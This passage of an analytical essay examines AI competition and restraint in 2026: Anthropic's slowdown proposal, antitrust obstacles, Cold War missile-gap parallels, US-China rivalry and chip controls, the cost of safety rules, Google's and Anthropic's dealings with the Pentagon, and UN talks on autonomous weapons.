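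Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, which is a fair objection to the claim that the company had stopped. The objection is weaker against the pretraining delay, which affects a model that customers wouldn't have seen for months, so any loss of sales will come in 2027. The hold on releases should affect sales sooner, but Anthropic hasn't said which launches it pushed back, so nobody can work out what the hold cost it in sales.

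**A slowdown suits the leaders.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and doesn't think the winner should set the pace. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for firms with large legal teams would let those firms write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

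How much a rule helps the leader depends on who has to follow it. Suppose a company is three months ahead and has to stop for two months at a safety threshold. If it stops alone, its lead shrinks to one month. If its rival must also stop for two months at the same threshold, the lead returns to three. A common rule therefore protects the leader only from losing ground through its own caution, and it doesn't change the order of the companies. Audits and paperwork are a bigger worry, because they cost a small company proportionally more. Amodei's plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it was catching up.

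**Coordination may be illegal.** American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and coordination on the pace of AI is now being challenged in court under that law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman thought companies could begin coordinating without an antitrust exemption. They may both be right, because common safety tests are much easier to defend legally than an agreed schedule for training runs.

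Every company pause of 2026 was unilateral, perhaps partly because a company that pauses alone makes no agreement that could violate antitrust law. Announcing that it will slow down if others do still carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that it would raise prices if its rival cooperated. Safety is a better motive than higher prices, but a company's lawyers would still prefer a law requiring every developer to wait.

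**Some critics think the proposals are too weak.** Just before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its offices, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will do a great deal of good, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

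Only the first reason concerns rivals. If China and every other competitor agreed to stop, Amodei would still have the other two. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would then support a halt. If he wouldn't, competition explains why Anthropic won't slow down further on its own, but not why it is building the technology at all.

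## Is the rivalry real, or does talk of a race create it?

Amodei worries more about China than about any other authoritarian state. The main objection to arguments like his is that the rival may be less of a threat than people say. Americans overestimated the German bomb project, and companies, armed services and politicians can all benefit when a rival is overestimated. If most of the pressure to build is domestic, an agreement with the rival won't relieve it.

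### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could in principle carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets could soon have hundreds of ICBMs, and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap".

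| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with few more expected soon |
| What historians now think | About 4 launchers in service in September 1961 |

The estimate fell so sharply in the summer of 1961 because spy satellites had by then photographed most of the places where the missiles could have been. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better design. By the end of that year the United States had several dozen ICBMs, and more missiles on submarines, so the gap was in America's favor.

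Several people gained from the error. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, warned of it for years, using figures from an executive at Convair, which made America's first ICBM. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the Navy. Khrushchev, who had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, gained too, because the Americans' fear made his weak force look strong.

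The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes how White House staff told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do the same job as the 950 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was asking for. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

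Still, the Soviet Union was a hostile power with nuclear weapons, and it had tested an ICBM first. The Americans did have a rival, but they misjudged how far ahead it was. Governments usually decide how much money to spend and how many precautions to skip based on how far ahead they think a rival is, so this kind of mistake can matter even when the rival is real.

### Weapons that begin at home

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the two superpowers developed new weapons. He found that American weapons usually began with laboratory scientists who saw that something was possible, found officers who wanted it, and then looked for support in Congress and the Pentagon. They often cited the Soviet threat at this later stage, to justify a project that already existed. Soviet weapons more often began with an order from the leadership.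 Secrecy and central planning discouraged Soviet designers from promoting their own ideas, so a big new programme usually had to wait for such an order, which was often a response to something the Americans had done.

His main example is the small battlefield nuclear weapon. American scientists and officers were promoting the idea by the end of the 1940s, and the Korean War gave them their opportunity. The Soviet leadership took it up only after the American programme was well under way.

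Evangelista's pattern has exceptions, including the ICBM, which the Soviets tested first. His argument also undermines the rivalry explanation only for the United States. On his account, the Soviets were reacting to a rival, whatever the Americans' own reasons were. A race can start with one side acting for its own reasons, as long as the other side feels it has to follow.

Other explanations concern the organisations that build and use weapons. In the early 1970s, the political scientist James Kurth noticed that the American government usually gave a large aerospace company a new military contract soon after it finished one for a similar product. He called this pattern the follow-on imperative. The pattern suggests that officials sometimes bought aircraft to keep a factory open. Herbert York, who reexamined the hydrogen bomb decision, argued in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that the United States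 had taken most of the steps that sped up the arms race, often without waiting to see whether they were needed.

Missiles with several warheads are a good test, because their official justification disappeared. American officials said they needed the missiles to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited such defences to a token number, but the Americans kept deploying the new missiles. The Soviets deployed their own a few years later, which then worried American planners.

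But domestic interests can't fully explain the arms race, because they remained after it ended with the Cold War. In 1992 the weapons laboratories, the Air Force and the aerospace companies needed work as much as before. Yet the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons that year, and its stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 10,500 in 2000. So domestic interests seem to explain which weapons a country buys, and why it buys too many, better than they explain why it is in an arms race.

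### Selling a race with China

American AI also starts in laboratories, but private ones, and their owners have often used China to ask for things. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and others. Among its examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".
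- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
- In its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

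Companies have also used the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says America must stop selling advanced chips to China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. If people can cite the race in support of whatever policy they already wanted, it probably isn't much of the reason they want it. Transformer acknowledges that some of these people believe what they say. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research groups that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's chip policy.

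A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so the more important evidence concerns China. Transformer reports that the country's main plan for AI, called AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on putting AI into factories, services and government. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, as it presumably would for a crash programme. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised around $2 billion at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

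Some evidence suggests that the rivalry is real. A 2017 Chinese government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies' low spending is also ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on computing power when they have so few advanced chips. That may well be right, but if so, China isn't choosing to hold back the way Sweden did with the bomb. Nobody knows what Chinese companies would do if they had as many chips as they wanted.

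### Signs of a real contest

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments don't usually give up that much trade unless they believe they have a rival. Chinese companies have worked to get around the rules. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others, accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the export rules didn't cover.

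Chinese developers also copy American models through distillation, in which they ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers. Anthropic says they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. OpenAI and Google have complained of the same thing.

In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It wants the government to enforce the chip rules better, close the loophole for foreign data centres and punish distillation. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and loses money when somebody copies them. But its claims about smuggling and foreign data centres rest on court cases and press reports that others can check.

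Four months after this paper, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Anthropic argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate, so a large lead would give everyone time to be careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, though *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a bigger lead could also raise the risk.

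The plan could be hard for China to accept. Anthropic says safety talks with China would go best while America has a large advantage, so China would have to fall one or two years behind and then discuss precautions with the country that had held it back. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers its rival a share of its discoveries in return, but Anthropic's paper includes no such offer to China. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that an AI race between the two countries "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out.

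### How a false belief comes true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and fears it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He and Stephen Cave had already argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing.

The stag hunt shows how talk of a race could create one. With the payoffs given at the start, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose two governments both put that chance at 60 per cent, so both hold back and get 4 each. Then companies wrongly persuade one government that the other has a secret crash programme, and it lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. Holding back is now worth 2.2 to it and building is worth 2.4, so it builds. The other government sees this and builds too, because building is the best reply to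 building, and each side gets 2 instead of 4.

Finding out the truth doesn't end the race, because by then neither side gains by stopping alone. Something like this may have happened with missiles. The Americans knew by September 1961 that they were ahead, and they went on to build their 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviets, who were now a long way behind, expanded their own force so fast that by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. (They had other reasons as well, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.)

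Mistaken talk of a race can create one only if the two sides would otherwise have held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have built the technology anyway. So anyone who blames the companies for creating the race assumes that Washington and Beijing were in a stag hunt, or close to one, which supporters of racing deny.

Trust can also be a mistake. A government that holds back because it wrongly thinks its rival is doing so gets 1 instead of 2, and the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons show that the danger is real. Advice to stop talking about a race is therefore good only if the rival isn't racing. In 1961 satellite photographs could settle the question, because missiles stood in the open on large launch sites. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the pictures don't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or recommending videos.

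The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay argues that talk of an AI race has already created one. Washington restricted chip exports to China because it feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage. In the essay's account, the restrictions alerted Beijing to the same idea, pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and made it much harder to agree on safety rules. The essay also warns that if either government thought the other was about to reach AGI, it might attack the other's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

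Anthropic replies to part of this by pointing out that Beijing launched its big programmes for making its own chips years before the export controls, so the controls can't have started that effort. They could still have intensified it, and they would have been very useful to Chinese officials who wanted more money for chips. Transformer gives a similar example from a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House had published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. When American companies cite Chinese ambitions as a reason not to regulate them, they may be giving Chinese companies the same argument.

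### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Even if the race is real, that doesn't necessarily mean America would lose it by being careful. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and tries to estimate how much safety rules would slow America down. It considers laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find.

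Two non-profits that do this kind of testing, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allows $25 million for a company that did all the testing itself. He expects the next big training run to cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the figure nearer to 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for measures that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America has ten times as much computing power as China, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best with these measures in place, instead of 10 times.

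Alexander says a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If the time gained depends on the ratio between the two sides, so that going from 1 to 10 gains as much time as going from 10 to 100, we can calculate how many days a rule would set one side back.

| What changes | American advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to the cost of training | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
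| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Rules double the cost | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| America sells China advanced chips | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of what large exports would do to the balance. The projection covers only the chips each side would add in 2026, so the effect on the total would be smaller. Chip sales still matter far more than safety tests. Alexander finds it odd that David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, warned that safety rules would make the US lose the race while he worked to loosen the controls on chips.

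One of several weaknesses in Alexander's estimate is that it treats precautions as an expense, when the delay they cause may matter more. If Amodei's proposed waiting period stopped all American progress for 60 days and Chinese companies didn't wait, each new generation of models would take 60 days off the American lead, and a six-month lead would be gone after three generations. That is much more than 1 per cent. But this is a worst case, because American companies could keep doing research with their older models, and Chinese companies that learn by copying would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

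The lead may also be smaller than he assumes. A tenfold advantage in computing power ought to put American models a year or two ahead, but Anthropic estimated in May that the lead was "at least several months". Smuggled chips and distillation could explain the difference. The contest also depends on more than computing power. Alexander himself thinks China hopes to win by using AI more widely, for example in factories and drones. He thinks rules that frighten ordinary businesses away from AI, such as Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms, could do real damage to America's position in that part of the contest.

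Some rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft, and keeping a model from Chinese spies would help America more than saving a few days of development time. Requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle. Tests could also help prevent a small disaster that frightens Congress into hasty bans, which would cost the industry much more than the tests do.

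This arithmetic doesn't support a long halt by America alone, but few people want one. Alexander says even Pause AI, a campaign group at the far end of the debate, mainly asks for a treaty that China would sign too. Competition with China is therefore a reasonable objection to a unilateral halt of a year or more, but a poor objection to safety tests. It's also irrelevant to the rivalry between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are closer to each other than any of them is to China. An American law could deal with that rivalry without a treaty, and the drawback would be the loss of any of America's lead over China that the law used up.

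### What the two governments say

President Trump has rejected a slowdown several times. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). The next day he called the idea that AI would take over "a hoax". In a November interview with CBS, he said he didn't mind guardrails unless they would put America in "a deep second position", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He also said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

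The remark about guardrails that gave that article its title is wrong. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, though largely to control what the chatbots say about politics. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* describes an updated safety framework in which the Chinese internet regulator tells developers to watch for AI that could escape human control.

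Sacks took a different line on the companies, writing in September that they should slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* (2026). This is a fair challenge to a company that blames Washington, but Sacks ignores antitrust law and the risk that a company slowing down alone could fall behind the others.

Beijing was no keener on the proposals. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He called for open development that benefits everyone, and neither accepted nor expressly refused a slower pace. Mint quotes a blunter editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, as saying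 that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI and keep China out of global governance. The suspicion was understandable, since his company had published a plan in May for a 12 to 24 month lead. Senior people in Chinese AI companies have mostly not asked for a slowdown either.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times'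 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The announced terms don't commit either country to slow down. A warning channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which was the purpose of the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. The two sides kept adding missiles for decades while it was in place.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued new rules against remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two men reached an understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions. Trump told NBC that they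 both favored at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (2026).

According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026), Trump said at the same summit that the United States would not allow any global regulation that could restrain the technology. If he were racing only out of fear of China, he would presumably welcome a rule that also bound China, provided inspectors could enforce it. But he talked about prosperity and growth, and the Chinese government wants AI for much the same reasons. If both governments mean what they say, they are currently closer to Deadlock, the game in which both sides prefer to go ahead, than to a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about each other would then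 change little. To prefer restraint, both governments would have to fear the technology itself more, as Amodei and Altman say they already do.

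## Can firms and states hold back on military AI?

The American and Chinese governments also want AI for their armed forces. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

### Google and Project Maven

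The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people, and Google agreed to help build it. Google told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March. A week later Pichai promised that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. He added that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as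 cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main one and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. By February 2024 American forces had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Researchers at Georgetown University reported that an army unit using the system needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

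Google's refusal therefore moved the capability to other suppliers. It may also have delayed Maven, though it's unclear by how much. The staff had more success changing Google's own conduct, but only for a time. In 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which its pledge allowed. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

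Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that a global competition for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on national security.

That explanation fits the restraint claim well, but it leaves out Google's financial incentives. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract to calm a large protest. By 2025 military AI was a big business, and the company had shown that it could withstand staff protests. China's ambitions had been public since 2017, so rivalry with China alone doesn't explain why Google waited until 2025.

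### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted military work. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that work without human control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei objected to such weapons partly because he thought AI wasn't yet reliable enough for them.

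The Pentagon could still do a great deal within these limits. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Claude to identify almost a thousand targets, according to a Washington Post report summarised by RTVI. Using Claude this way didn't breach the limit on weapons as long as people decided whether to strike.

The Pentagon punished the refusal on 3 March 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". His department gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. The government had previously kept this label for foreign competitors, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic said the ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University's analysts are sceptical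 of the company and think the two limits also helped build its brand.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract was not an adversary, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

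The second law is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two to one that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

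Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

The majority's reasoning especially penalizes limits that a firm can build into its model. Such limits are more effective than written ones, which depend on the customer to obey them, but the court treated Anthropic's ability to build them in as part of the risk.

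### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Altman said the agreement kept to the same two principles, no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses. Its ban on letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own applied only where the law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a more explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans.

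The Pentagon can weaken OpenAI's limit on weapons by rewriting its own policy, without any change to OpenAI's contract. Such a rewrite would not have changed Anthropic's limit.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Nvidia mainly sells chips and Oracle mainly rents out computers, so they can't replace Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have their own frontier models. As with individual scientists, one company's refusal has little effect when several others can and will do the work.

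Anthropic's refusal probably didn't deny the Pentagon any capability. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official saying that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that's true, Anthropic's limit on weapons ruled out something the Pentagon might do later, and by then the Pentagon will have other suppliers. The dispute did make both issues public, and it may have pushed OpenAI to ask for more than it otherwise would have, though that would be a small change in the terms.

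The punishment could make other companies less willing to refuse. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the courts rule, and of customers who might delay buying. Yet the dispute didn't stop Anthropic's record share sale in November. A company with a large civilian business can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a small defence firm probably couldn't.

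### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, a person activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a description of the target. The person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous, even if AI helps the pilot to see. An autonomous weapon needn't contain any AI, and a landmine is a very crude example.

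Speed is an older reason to leave people out of the decision to fire. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down automatically. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second is first detected 20 kilometres away, the crew has about 67 seconds to respond. That is barely enough time to deal with one missile, let alone ten. These guns cause relatively little controversy because they mostly defend ships against objects rather than people.

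Jamming is the newer reason, and the war in Ukraine has made it urgent. A pilot needs a radio link to control a drone, and both armies broadcast signals that disrupt it. In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many to electronic warfare. Both sides responded with software for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot marks a target on the screen, the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link fails.

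Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. These figures come from a war rather than controlled tests, so they may be too high. But even half that improvement would be hard for an army to give up while its enemy kept using the software.

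In this system, a person still chooses the target. The next step is to let the drone search for one, which may need only new software. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have already used such drones, but only in a few cases. Outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in a given attack.

Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a cable. Since 2024 Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long. Nobody can jam the fibre, and the pilot keeps control until the end of the flight. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it means that jamming doesn't force an army to remove the pilot from every attack.

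### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and operators must follow the laws of war. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

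A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. It exempts several kinds, such as weapons that defend a base or a ship from sudden attack while a person supervises. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but what counts as appropriate can differ between weapons, so it restrains the Pentagon mostly by requiring several senior officials to sign off.

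The directive may soon become less restrictive. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's summary of the Washington Post report.

In April the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. At present a person starts each action, but the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

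This is an official statement of the argument from rivalry, though it concerns what might become necessary. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions, and it may intend to keep it that way for years. But a government that expects to need such weapons has little reason to sign a treaty against them now.

The Pentagon is also reorganising its forces around drones. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. People can pilot these weapons remotely, but an army that wants to fly many thousands at once will struggle to find a pilot for each one.

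### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified the treaty can block a decision. The 2021 review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021).

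Most governments want more than that. A committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted on autonomous weapons several times. In 2023 it expressed concern about them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against, while China and Israel abstained. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, so states give up nothing by voting for them.

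The states with the most advanced weapons are more cautious about binding rules. Russia argues that existing law is enough. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but has long preferred voluntary principles to a treaty. In late 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China says it favours a ban, but in a 2022 paper it defined unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so this ban would barely restrict China.

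A group of government experts spent three years on a text and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to RTVI's summary of the Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats used the final 15 hours or so to remove requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. According to the Post, some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, which the United States was then rewriting.

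The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to a Guardian report cited by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Russia dragged out the proceedings to prevent such negotiations, and the United States didn't support binding rules either. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, although few countries have a stronger military reason to want these weapons.

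The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years but did not decide whether it would be binding. The expert group can recommend that it be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The talks now have a text to work on, but the states that weakened it in September can block it again in 2028.

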